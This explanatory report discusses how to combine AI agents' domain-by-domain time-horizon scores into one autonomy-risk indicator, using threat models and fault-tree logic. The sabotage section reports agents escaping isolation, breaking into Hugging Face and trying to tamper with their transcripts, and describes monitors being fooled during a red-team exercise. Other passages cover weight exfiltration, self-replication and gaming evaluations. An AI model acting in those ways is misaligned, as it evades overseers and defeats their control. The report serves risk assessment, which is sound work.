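# Combining AI agents' scores across domains into one indicator of autonomy risk

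## What the indicator is for and what goes into it

An indicator of autonomy risk is a single number or level that summarises how well an AI system can do long, difficult work without human direction. Such indicators exist because AI systems have uneven abilities. A system may finish a programming job that would take a professional a working day, then fail at a ten-minute task that involves clicking through a website. Tests therefore score each kind of work separately. Someone has to combine the scores into one judgement about danger, and the choice of formula can change that judgement.

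The judgement helps decide whether a system that acts alone has become capable enough to need stronger safeguards. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models, broke this decision into parts in an early example protocol for autonomy risks. A developer may want to store a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model, which a thief could copy), use the model inside the company, release it, or build a more powerful version. For each action, the developer needs to know the score above which more protection is needed. To set that score, the developer must judge how much risk of catastrophe is acceptable and how likely a system with a given score is to cause one. The developer must also allow for how the model might change after the test. For instance, if a developer gives the weights away, strangers can train the model further.

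Some developers set out such commitments in a safety framework, a published policy on which capabilities call for which safeguards. A capability threshold is the level of capability at which the policy requires stronger safeguards or a new risk assessment. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives the example of being able to help people with basic technical backgrounds create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An autonomy threshold concerns what the system could do itself rather than how it could help a human attacker.

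### Threats, agents and time horizons

A threat model describes how an AI system could cause harm and which abilities it would need. One example is the "rogue deployment" in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a set of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. METR asked whether the agents then in use inside AI companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start one. It concluded that they plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make it highly robust against security and monitoring. Task scores are evidence only about the means. An agent with alarming scores may have no inclination to misbehave, and good monitoring may catch it if it does, so the indicator is only one input to a risk assessment.

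METR's protocol defines autonomy risk fairly broadly. It covers any system that can carry out a substantial harmful task from end to end without humans being the bottleneck. A person may start the harm by stealing the weights and setting the model to work, and the system may hire or manipulate people along the way. The protocol excludes a model that only gives a would-be poisoner good advice, or one that makes convincing fake videos. Those dangers need separate tests, because no way of combining autonomy scores will measure them.

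An agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task of many steps without a person directing each one. For example, an agent told that a server keeps crashing might read the logs, edit a configuration file, restart the machine and check whether the fault has gone. This ability comes partly from the model and partly from the harness, which *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on agents, defines as the software around the model: the loop that keeps it acting, the tools, the memory and the logic for recovering from errors. The same model completes measurably longer tasks in a better harness and can do worse in a less suitable one. *CEO-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on running a simulated business, kept the model fixed and replaced its own minimal harness with Claude Code and Codex, two popular harnesses for programming. The agents took far fewer turns per simulated day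 and performed worse. A score therefore measures a model in a particular harness, and a low score may be due to the harness.

A domain is a kind of work measured by its own set of tasks, such as running a business. The models in *CEO-Bench* were weak in that domain. When the researchers cut the simulation to 50 days, a tenth of its usual length, no model finished with more cash than it started with. Yet *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) reports that by 2026 the best agents could handle software tasks of more than ten hours.

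Those ten hours are a time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an agent completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. The hours measure how hard the task is, and the agent typically finishes several times faster than a person would. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which estimates horizons by fitting a curve to an agent's successes and failures, gives GPT-5 a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So a 50% horizon partly reflects chance variation between attempts and partly reflects which tasks the agent can do at all. Completing many short tasks also doesn't count as completing a long one. METR treats a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour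 task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could divide them up. Debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new fault, can't be divided this way.

The success rate used to measure horizons matters a good deal. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* points out that horizons at 80% success are several times shorter than at 50%. A plan with dozens of consecutive steps needs more than 50% reliability at each step.

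METR first measured horizons almost entirely on software and research tasks, and its *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) set out to address that limitation. The researcher Thomas Kwa, summarizing the results for METR (2026), wrote that horizons in mathematics were fairly similar to those in software, while horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the models saw poorly. Kwa put Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

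The factor of 40 to 100 dates from 2025. Both kinds of horizon have grown since then, but at similar rates, so the ratio between them should still be about the same. If horizons double every seven months, the rate METR first measured for software, a gap of 40 to 100 times amounts to a lag of three to four years. If they double every four months, the faster pace METR saw hints of in 2024, a domain where agents look hopeless today may be only about two years behind the best one.

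Breadth is the number of domains in which an agent reaches a stated level of competence. An agent that can do day-long jobs in programming and cybersecurity but nowhere else has a breadth of two at the one-day level. The same agent's breadth might be six at the ten-minute level, so any claim about breadth needs to include the task length.

### Why anyone wants a single number

If a developer publishes only a separate score for each domain, eight domains may give eight different answers to whether progress is speeding up. Combining the scores into one series gives a single answer. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* used a general capability index, which statistically estimates one number per model from its scores on many benchmarks. The best score on the index had grown almost twice as fast over the latest two years as over the two before, with the change of pace in April 2024.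 Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported a comparable finding by METR that year, which put Anthropic's rate of improvement on well-defined tasks at about double its earlier pace, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. An early warning depends on trends like these because the developer wants to know how much time remains before the next model crosses a line.

A number also lets a developer commit itself before it knows the result. METR wanted a protocol that a company could specify ahead of time and an evaluator could apply with few judgement calls. It worried that a company that crossed its threshold and then designed new tests to replace the old ones would feel strong pressure to design tests it would pass. The largest recent proposal for an advance commitment, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), instead argues for common limits across the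 industry based on perplexity and other measurements. Perplexity, or equivalently loss, measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. Developers would promise not to cross a limit until they had reached a set milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

Another consideration is outside checking. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) consider a concrete metric harder to game than a promise to write a convincing argument for safety. It can still be gamed, since a highly capable model that never outputs the letter Z would have infinitely bad perplexity and so pass under any limit. They want competent auditors to look for subtler versions of this trick. Autonomy tests have a simpler weakness, which METR acknowledges in its protocol. A model that has just been trained as a helpful assistant does badly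 at long tasks until someone works on its harness and prompts, so a developer that prefers a low score can get one by not doing that work.

Auditors also need to be able to show their evidence. When METR reviewed Anthropic, the company redacted most of what METR considered its most useful evidence. Infobae reported that METR thought the public had to trust METR's judgement more than is ideal. Publishing the indicator's formula and inputs, and not only the final number, would reduce the trust required.

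### What one number leaves out

The debate over perplexity shows how a single measure can fail. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), welcomed OpenAI's data in the reply *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* but saw three drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on the reply, gives the figures behind one of them. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a loss of 0.876 and scored 137 on Anthropic's general capability index, while OpenAI's o3 had a worse loss, 0.902, but scored 149. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3, because reinforcement learning, the later stage of training, had raised o3's abilities without changing its loss.

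An autonomy score can miss things in the same way. METR's protocol combines all its tasks into one horizon, and it lists the kinds of systems this would miss: a model that is extraordinarily persuasive but poor at using a computer, or one that knows nothing of software engineering but excels at everything else. METR accepted this because it expected the first dangerous autonomous models to be quite general, at least across language-based work on a computer. If abilities rise more or less together, a rough combined score is enough. But the gap between software and screen use suggests that they rise at similar speeds from very different starting points, so a combined score could reach a given level well before or well after models have the abilities that a particular threat requires.

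One alternative is to report the measurements separately. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* does this for how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee the actions of agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Separate figures keep more information than a single indicator. But the decision about safeguards is still yes or no, and anyone who bases it on several figures has combined them somehow. Without a written rule, outsiders can't tell how the figures were combined or check that the same figures would lead to the same decision next year.

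### Three invented agents

The table gives time horizons, in hours at 50% success, for three agents in eight domains. All the agents and figures are invented.

| Domain | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 64 | 8 | 16 |
| AI research | 64 | 8 | 16 |
| Cyber operations | 32 | 8 | 16 |
| Data analysis | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Office documents | 2 | 4 | 16 |
| Computer use through the screen | 1 | 4 | 16 |
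| Running a small business | 0.5 | 4 | 16 |
| Dealing with people | 0.5 | 4 | 0.25 |

Agent A is a technical specialist. Its ratio of 64 to 1 between software engineering and screen use is within the range METR found for real models in 2025. Agent B can do at least half a working day's work in every domain but excels in none. Agent C can do two days' work in seven domains, but at most 15 minutes of work dealing with people.

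Real figures would be much less precise. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In May 2026 it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had, and Agent A's 64 hours would have been well above that limit. The example treats every figure as exact so that any disagreement about the agents comes from how the scores are combined.

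Which of the three is the most dangerous depends on the threat. Someone who fears that an agent will speed up or sabotage AI research inside a developer will probably point to A. If the agent has to earn money, rent servers and talk its way past a suspicious supplier, A looks nearly harmless and B looks worrying. C is harder to judge. It beats B in seven domains out of eight, but its one weakness, dealing with people, may be fatal to the plan or may not matter at all, for instance if a human accomplice does the talking. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) argues that a severe deficiency in an essential faculty holds back a whole system whatever its other strengths. That would suggest C is less dangerous, but only if the threat makes dealing with people essential.

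So the answer depends on the threat and on the aggregation rule, the formula that turns scores in several domains into one number or level. There are four families of rules. An average is a compensatory rule, meaning that strength in one domain can make up for weakness in another. A weakest-link rule uses the lowest score among the required domains. A counting rule gives the number of domains in which the agent's time horizon reaches the cutoff for mastery. A profile shows both breadth and task length. One example is a breadth-by-horizon curve, which shows, for every h, the share of domains in which an agent's time horizon is at least h.

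## Working out which abilities each threat requires

The choice between an average and a weakest-link rule depends on whether an AI system trying to carry out the threat could use programming skill to make up for poor skill at dealing with people. The threat model should therefore determine the aggregation rule before anyone looks at the scores. In its protocol, METR was already moving toward this approach. It wanted later versions to give separate levels for abilities such as social engineering and software development instead of one score, supported by a more detailed account of how each risk would unfold.

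Reliability engineering, the study of how failures of parts lead to failure of the whole, has a method for writing such accounts. According to NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002), the nuclear industry took up numerical risk assessment after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. NASA avoided it until after the Challenger accident in 1986, because an early calculation had given a mission an unacceptably low chance of success. A developer could likewise be tempted to abandon an indicator that gives an unwelcome result.

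### All, any or enough

Suppose a pumping station needs both electricity and enough pumping capacity. This is an AND structure, because the station stops if either fails. The electricity can come from the grid or from a generator, which is an OR structure, because one source is enough. The station has four pumps, and any three can meet demand. This is a k-out-of-n structure, in which at least k of the n components must work. AND is the special case where k = n, and OR is the special case where k = 1.

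For components that wear out, *Reliability analysis of semicoherent systems through their lattice polynomial descriptions* (2008) gives the lifetime of each structure. An AND structure lasts as long as its shortest-lived component, and an OR structure lasts as long as its longest-lived one. A k-out-of-n structure lasts until fewer than k components still work.

The same arithmetic applies to time horizons when a threat requires tasks of length h in several domains. If the threat requires all the domains, the longest h at which an agent qualifies is its lowest time horizon among them, because its time horizon must be at least h in every one. If any one domain is enough, the longest h is the agent's highest time horizon. If the threat requires any k of the domains, the longest h is the agent's kth highest time horizon. For a threat that required any five of the eight domains, Agent A would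 score 2 hours, Agent B 4 hours and Agent C 16 hours.

Structures can nest, so that the result of one is an input to the next. The pumping station's lifetime is the minimum of two numbers: the longer of the two electricity sources' lifetimes, and the third-longest pump lifetime. *Constructive covers of a finite set* (2020) describes the whole class of "coherent" systems as nested AND and OR structures. *Towards the Formal Performance Analysis of Multistate Coherent Systems* (2021) uses the same minimum and maximum for components with several grades of performance between broken and perfect, which makes them more like AI abilities. Engineers usually want the system to work, but here the system is an attack, which everyone except the attacker wants to fail.

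The resulting score is a task length, not a probability of success. If a plan has four independent steps, each as long as the agent's 50% time horizon in that domain, an agent with one try at each step completes the plan about 6% of the time. Retries raise that rate where the situation allows them. Separate scores also don't measure how well an agent combines its abilities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that a loss of control would require several abilities used in sequence, over long periods and in real environments.

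### An AI system that copies itself

In this threat, an AI system sustains and copies itself outside its developer's control. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) divides this ability into exfiltration, in which the model copies its own weights to an outside server, and adaptation to the new surroundings. METR's protocol cites a preliminary investigation of what an AI system would need to acquire, pay for and maintain its own processors at scale. Together these sources suggest an AND structure, in which the system must be able to copy its weights out, keep itself running and raise the money it needs.

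Published lists of the abilities involved differ. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) lists coding, reasoning, mathematics, instruction following, knowledge and agentic ability for self-replication, but not earning money or handling people. Yet one obstacle in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* was that, as of early 2026, models couldn't reliably pass the identity checks needed to open a cloud computing account. In at least one laboratory study, though, a model had already copied code and weights, which the researchers presented as its own, to new servers.

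*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) reports disagreement on whether self-replication is strictly necessary for this kind of danger, citing among others METR's 2024 analysis of rogue replication by Clymer and colleagues. The system may not need to exfiltrate its own weights either, since a human could steal them. There is also little evidence on what models can do. Uuk and colleagues found two suitable studies of autonomous replication, and their results conflicted.

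*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites a METR estimate that the system must be able to do tasks that take weeks, far longer than GPT-5's limit of roughly two hours. That gap has since narrowed considerably for programming. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, describes agents completing software projects that would take experts days or weeks, provided that progress was easy to check. Programming may therefore no longer be the main obstacle.

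A threat also shouldn't require a time horizon of weeks in every domain, because some tasks, such as persuading a supplier, take minutes. One solution is to divide the agent's time horizon in each domain by the length the threat requires there, then take the minimum of the results. Suppose the threat requires 32 hours in cyber operations and 0.25 hours in dealing with people. Agent C, with time horizons of 16 hours and 0.25 hours, scores 16/32 = 0.5 on cyber operations and 0.25/0.25 = 1 on people. Its overall score is 0.5, so its cyber time horizon would have to double to meet the requirement. Its apparently fatal weakness in dealing with people doesn't lower the score, because the threat requires only 0.25 hours there. The calculations below use one required length for all domains to keep the arithmetic easy to follow.

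### Automation of AI research

One threat is that AI systems could improve AI so quickly that people can't keep up. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) divides AI research into choosing ideas, designing experiments (which includes writing code and preparing data), and analysing the results. All three stages are necessary, but AI need not do all of them, because human researchers can do the rest. METR's protocol leaves open whether AI could double the pace of progress with a few narrow abilities or would have to automate the whole process.

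In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which matter to the wider economy. Their condition for algorithmic progress to keep accelerating by itself depends only on the narrow ones. An agent like A could therefore be dangerous in this respect even if it were very bad at running a shop.

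Their model also shows how a neglected part of the work limits overall efficiency. Suppose training requires two processes whose computing requirements add up. If their efficiencies are A₁ and A₂, overall efficiency A is given by 1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂. If both start at 1, A is 0.5. If AI then makes only the second process a hundred times more efficient, A rises to 0.99. A cannot exceed 1, however efficient the second process becomes. Taking the minimum of A₁ and A₂ would have shown no improvement, so the minimum understates early progress, though it is a good guide to where progress stalls. The same arithmetic applies to researchers' time if AI speeds up coding but not the choice of experiments.

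In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), optimists and sceptics alike distinguished having research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder for AI. Two of them thought that producing ideas was easy and that telling good ones from bad was the hard part. There is already some evidence that judging ideas is not a fixed barrier for AI. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* describes an experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, sometimes more accurately than human experts.

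In *ZGCM-1* (2026), the developers of a model for mathematics and web search rated AI's autonomy in 11 parts of their own work, on a scale where level 5 is full autonomy. They rated AI at level 4 for running experiments and for deployment engineering, meaning that it worked independently towards objectives set by people. They rated it at level 2 for designing model architectures and for designing learning algorithms, meaning that it followed procedures specified by people. The other seven parts were at level 3. Combining these ratings with an AND structure gives 2, averaging them gives 3, and an OR structure gives 4. Reporting any one of these figures therefore implies a position on whether AI must be able to design algorithms to be dangerous.

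The data don't yet show which abilities AI agents would need to automate AI research. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) found preliminary evidence that agents couldn't yet do such research, but acknowledged that automating it might not depend on the skills tested. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) argue that fast enough automation could overcome the tasks that resist it, but they acknowledge that nobody has data on which tasks these will be. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this problem by looking at the effect on productivity. They estimate that progress would become self-reinforcing if each one-point rise in Epoch AI's capability index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimated the gain per point at 9% for the period since coding agents appeared, and thought it was rising.

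### Sabotage inside a developer

An AI system that already works inside a developer has access to computers and needs no income, so it doesn't need the business abilities in the replication threat, but it does need to be able to avoid being caught. The agents that METR studied for its 2026 assessment, the most capable internal ones at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, were noticeably weaker at stealth, strategic judgement and anticipating an adversary than at engineering. This fits METR's conclusion that only a small rogue deployment was plausible. A large one would have to stay hidden from an active investigation by the company, or survive a high-priority effort to shut it down.

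The amount of stealth that sabotage requires depends on the defences. A METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving model, and managed to disable or fool the monitors with modest effort. But the monitors didn't see the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR concluded that they would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had. Since the most capable models relied on written reasoning for hard tasks, METR thought current models would find the monitors very hard to beat. If future models can plan without writing it down, they will need less stealth to beat the same monitors, even if the company's security hasn't changed.

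Sabotage plausibly requires software engineering AND cyber operations AND stealth, and perhaps AI research if the target is a training run. None of the eight domains in the example measures stealth, so a developer would have to add one that does before any combining rule could score this threat. Cyber skill is a poor substitute, as an incident described by Chan and colleagues shows. About 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to be working on cyber tests in isolation, coordinated through a makeshift message board, reached the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They also tried to tamper with the transcripts of their own work. Cyber tests are relevant to the break-in but provide little evidence of whether the agents could have kept it secret.

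Sources disagree somewhat over how capable a saboteur must be. *Catastrophic sabotage as a major threat model for human-level AI systems* places the danger at roughly human-level ability, well short of superintelligence. Anthropic argued in its 2025 risk report that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined that report.

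### Gradual loss of control

The last threat doesn't require a rogue system. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well partly because they depend on people's work. Wages have made up about 60% of American GDP for over a century. If AI does the work more cheaply, people lose that income and the influence that comes with it. A government funded by taxes on AI profits has little reason to care what its citizens want. Companies that grow rich from automation can push politics and culture towards more of it, which makes the process hard to reverse even if AI never improves suddenly or tries to seize power.

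This scenario depends on whether AI outcompetes people in enough kinds of work, and Kulveit and colleagues speak of "almost all societal functions". No single ability is essential, so the scenario has a k-out-of-n structure with a high k. Nobody knows the value of k, and *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) repeats the call by Kulveit and colleagues for research to find the tipping points.

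A plain count also treats all domains as interchangeable. *Reliability analysis of semicoherent systems through their lattice polynomial descriptions* proves that a structure is k-out-of-n exactly when swapping components never changes the result. But an AI system that could do all office work would displace far more people than one that could do all cyber operations, so the count should probably weight domains by wages or jobs.

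Time horizons may be the wrong measure. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) argues that people will probably compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with autonomous agents, so they could begin to lose influence while time horizons are still short. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces a path from capable AI through widespread use and lost jobs to people who can't afford basic needs. Only the start of that path concerns AI's abilities, and much of the protection would have to come later, for example by making sure that people's needs are met. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), permanent disempowerment requires both that people lose their influence and that they have no realistic way to get it back.

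*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes accounts of gradual disempowerment for their shared assumption that technological progress will be uninterrupted. This assumption matters a lot when k is high, because stalled progress in a few large domains could put the threshold out of reach.

### Scoring the three agents

The requirements for the two threats below are simplified for illustration. Suppose that automating AI research requires both software engineering and AI research. Agent A is then the most concerning, with a score of min(64, 64) = 64 hours, compared with 16 hours for Agent C and 8 hours for Agent B.

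Suppose next that self-sustaining replication requires software engineering, cyber operations, running a business, and getting an account with a supplier, either by using its website or by persuading its staff. Either method is enough, so the calculation first takes the higher of the scores for computer use and dealing with people. It then takes the lowest of that score and the scores for the other three abilities.

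- Agent A: min(64, 32, 0.5, max(1, 0.5)) = 0.5 hours
- Agent B: min(8, 8, 4, max(4, 4)) = 4 hours
- Agent C: min(16, 16, 16, max(16, 0.25)) = 16 hours

The measurements are the same, but Agent A has gone from first to last and its score has fallen by a factor of 128. Agent C's weakness with people has no effect because the agent can use the website.

*Constructive covers of a finite set* describes two ways to read such a structure. A minimal path set is a smallest group of components that is enough to make the system work. Replication has two such sets, which both include software engineering, cyber operations and business; one adds computer use and the other adds dealing with people. A minimal cut set is a smallest group whose failure stops the system. Software engineering, cyber operations and business are each a cut set alone, but computer use and dealing with people block the threat only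 if the agent lacks both. To argue that an agent is safe, someone needs to show that it is weak in every ability in at least one cut set. C's score of a quarter of an hour for dealing with people isn't enough, because C would also have to be weak at computer use.

### When nobody knows the requirements

A reader could object that such precise requirements rest on guesswork. Uuk and colleagues assessed eight properties that threat models treat as necessary for loss of control, but deliberately didn't combine them into an overall estimate. Even together, the properties may not be sufficient, and no validated model specifies how they combine. Stix and colleagues found no consensus on which abilities are necessary, what smaller abilities make them up, what level of each is dangerous or how they add up. They advise policymakers to focus for now on where people deploy an AI system, what tools it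 can access and what it has permission to do.

The lists do overlap. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* names seven abilities relevant to loss of control, and *SysAdmin* (2026), a study of power-seeking by AI models, reports a list of five. Agency, deception, situational awareness (a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances) and autonomous replication appear on both lists and among the eight properties that Uuk and colleagues list. Persuasion appears on two of the three lists, and AI research only on the one in *SysAdmin*. Even the four shared abilities are hard to fit into an indicator built from time horizons, because situational awareness isn't a kind of work that takes a person a certain number of hours.

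Restricting an agent's tools and permissions is sensible whatever the indicator shows, but a developer still has to decide when to tighten those restrictions. Leaving out a list of required abilities doesn't remove the guesswork, because a plain average of eight domains assumes that all eight matter equally and that a high score in any one can make up for a low score in any other. This is a stronger assumption than most threat models require.

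It is better to state several plausible lists of required abilities and report the range of results. For replication, one list might treat a website as enough, a second might also require dealing with people, and a third might assume that a human accomplice handles the money and the accounts, leaving the agent only the technical work. The third stretches the definition of autonomy if the accomplice becomes the bottleneck, but a developer worried about stolen weights would want to see it.

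| Requirements for replication | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, cyber, business, and either computer use or people | 0.5 h | 4 h | 16 h |
| Software, cyber, business, computer use and people | 0.5 h | 4 h | 0.25 h |
| Software and cyber only, with a human accomplice | 32 h | 8 h | 16 h |

Each agent ranks first in one row. B's score ranges only from 4 to 8 hours, so a judgement about B barely depends on which list of required abilities is right. A's score ranges from 0.5 to 32 hours, and nearly all of that variation depends on whether A has human help. More tests of A's programming would waste money, but it would be very useful to find out how easily a thief could do the work other than programming.

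If the lists describe different routes to the same harm, the highest score is the right one to act on, because the agent needs only one route. If they are rival theories of a single route, the highest score is only the cautious choice, and a developer might reasonably give less weight to a list that few experts believe. Uuk and colleagues, who call their scoring rules a transparent procedure rather than a validated instrument, did something similar by varying how strictly they graded the studies. Their verdict on situational awareness moved from "highly implausible" under strict grading to possibly "weakly plausible" under generous grading.

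A range covers only the requirements someone has thought of. METR expected that access to each new generation of models would reveal both new risks and unexpected obstacles to old ones, so it advised setting the first thresholds very conservatively. Its protocol recommends that, in many cases, a developer whose model reaches a level of concern pause and build better tests before paying for expensive safeguards that may prove unnecessary.

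## Choosing the domains and measuring them on one scale

A list of required abilities names the domains to test but doesn't supply the tasks. Most of the large test suites now available were built to measure how much paid work AI can do, rather than autonomy risk. They are still the best source of ready-made tasks outside programming, so anyone building an indicator needs to know how their makers chose the work and what they left out.

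### Suites that span many occupations

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025) covers the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. From each sector, it selects the mostly digital occupations with the largest total wages. Workers in the resulting 44 occupations earn about $3 trillion a year in total. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work, and the average task takes an expert about seven hours. An expert in the same occupation grades a model by ranking its work against a human's without being told which is which.

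The best model in the first round, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of these comparisons. A second human expert would presumably also win or tie only about half the time, so the figure means that the model had nearly caught up with the experts, not that it failed half the tasks.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) samples the freelance market instead. It collects finished projects, mostly from freelancers on Upwork, along with the brief, the input files and the work the freelancer delivered. The median project took a person 11.5 hours. Human evaluators examine the AI's version and judge whether a reasonable client would accept it. Detailed marking schemes worked badly in early trials because a design could satisfy every item and still fall short of professional standards.

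*APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) covers three professions in more depth. Vidgen and colleagues had bankers, consultants and lawyers act out client projects for five to ten days, then wrote tasks that depend on the resulting emails, spreadsheets and documents. Each task has about four criteria on average, and an agent must meet all of them to pass. A language model marks the work, and it agreed with human markers on 98.5% of criteria.

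Two newer collections are broader. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) draws on more than 250 industry experts and uses the US government's classification of occupations. GDPWorks, a set of 83 tasks described in *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), adds 36 occupations to GDPval's 44 but does not weight them by GDP.

| Suite | Coverage | Tasks | Test of success | Reported score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 44 occupations | 1,320, of which 220 public | Blind comparison with an expert's work | Best model won or tied 47.6% (2025) |
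| Remote Labor Index | 23 categories of freelance work | 240 | Would a client accept it? | Best agent 2.5% (2025) |
| APEX-Agents | 3 professions | 480 | Every criterion met | Best agent 24.0% (January 2026) |
| Agents' Last Exam | 55 subfields in 13 industry clusters | Over 1,000 | Verifiable outcome | Average below 1% on the hardest tier (June 2026) |

These scores go out of date quickly. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the newest models complete substantially more freelance projects than their predecessors. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that its GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.5 percentage points higher than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). But that comparison used a measure that gives partial credit, and Fable's score left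 out nine of the 122 tasks. An autonomy indicator should count only fully completed tasks, because a person still has to finish the others.

### Economic weight or relevance to the threat

An indicator built from whatever benchmarks exist would mostly measure programming. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, used a language model to match tasks from 43 agent benchmarks to the 1,016 occupations in the American labour market. The tasks were overwhelmingly in the computer and mathematical category, which employs 7.6% of American workers. By their measure, management is 88% digital but appeared in only 1.4% of the benchmark examples, and legal work is 70% digital but appeared in 0.3%. They think benchmark makers choose work that is easy to specify and check, which seems right.

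GDPval had the broadest coverage of the 43 benchmarks, at 47.8% of the categories of work. Choosing occupations by wages is a good way to correct the tilt towards programming if the threat is gradual loss of control, which depends on how much of the economy AI can take over. It is a poor way to choose domains for the other threats. Copying model weights to an outside server or opening a cloud account under a false identity adds almost nothing to GDP, so a sample drawn by economic weight would include hardly any such tasks. It would include plenty of work that is of no use to a rogue AI system, such as real estate and nursing paperwork.

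The economic suites also leave out dealing with people, an ability that several threats involve. GDPval excludes communication between people, and Mazeika and colleagues rejected projects that required human interaction. Across all 43 benchmarks, Wang and colleagues found very little coverage of interacting with others, although most jobs involve it. A developer is therefore least likely to find ready-made tasks for this domain, which is the one in which Agent C is weak.

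It therefore makes sense to start from the list of abilities the threat requires, then look for tasks that test them. Of the eight domains in the example, METR's suite covers software engineering, AI research and cyber operations fairly well. GDPval and APEX-Agents could supply tasks for office documents and some data analysis. For computer use through the screen, *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) has 108 long tasks that move between applications and 31 websites hosted for the purpose. *CEO-Bench* could supply the simulated business. None of these covers dealing with people.

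The developer also has to decide how finely to divide the work. Software engineering, AI research and cyber operations all depend on programming, so Agent A's three high scores may partly reflect one skill measured three times. Merging them would leave A with one strong domain out of six. There is no neutral answer to this, but the developer can at least fix the list before seeing the scores. (How much weight each domain gets within an average is a separate choice.)

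### How a success rate becomes a time horizon

The suites report win rates, acceptance rates and pass rates on tasks of very different lengths. A 24% pass rate on two-hour tasks and a 2.5% pass rate on eleven-hour projects can't be combined directly. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed the time horizon to express a model's score in terms of how long tasks take people, and it also works as a common unit.

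The first step is to find how long each task takes a human. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt each task and takes the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts. Estimating the times is cheaper but less reliable. APEX-Agents reports that experts estimated 1.70 hours for a sample of tasks that took other experts 1.37 hours to carry out.

A logistic curve then relates success to the logarithm of human time:

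ln(p / (1 − p)) = β × (log₂ h − log₂ t)

Here p is the chance that the agent succeeds at a task that takes a person time t, h is the agent's 50% time horizon, and the slope β measures how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the right-hand side is zero, so p is 50%. Each doubling of t multiplies the odds of failure by e^β. On METR's original tasks, β averaged about 0.6, so each doubling multiplied those odds by about 1.8.

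Agent B has an 8-hour time horizon in software engineering. If the slope is 0.6, the curve gives B a 65% chance of success on a four-hour task, 77% on a two-hour task and 35% on a 16-hour task. An 80% chance of success means odds of 4 to 1, and ln 4 is 1.39. Dividing 1.39 by 0.6 gives 2.3, the number of times the task length has to halve from 8 hours to reach the 80% horizon. The 80% horizon is therefore about a fifth of the 50% horizon, or 1.6 hours.

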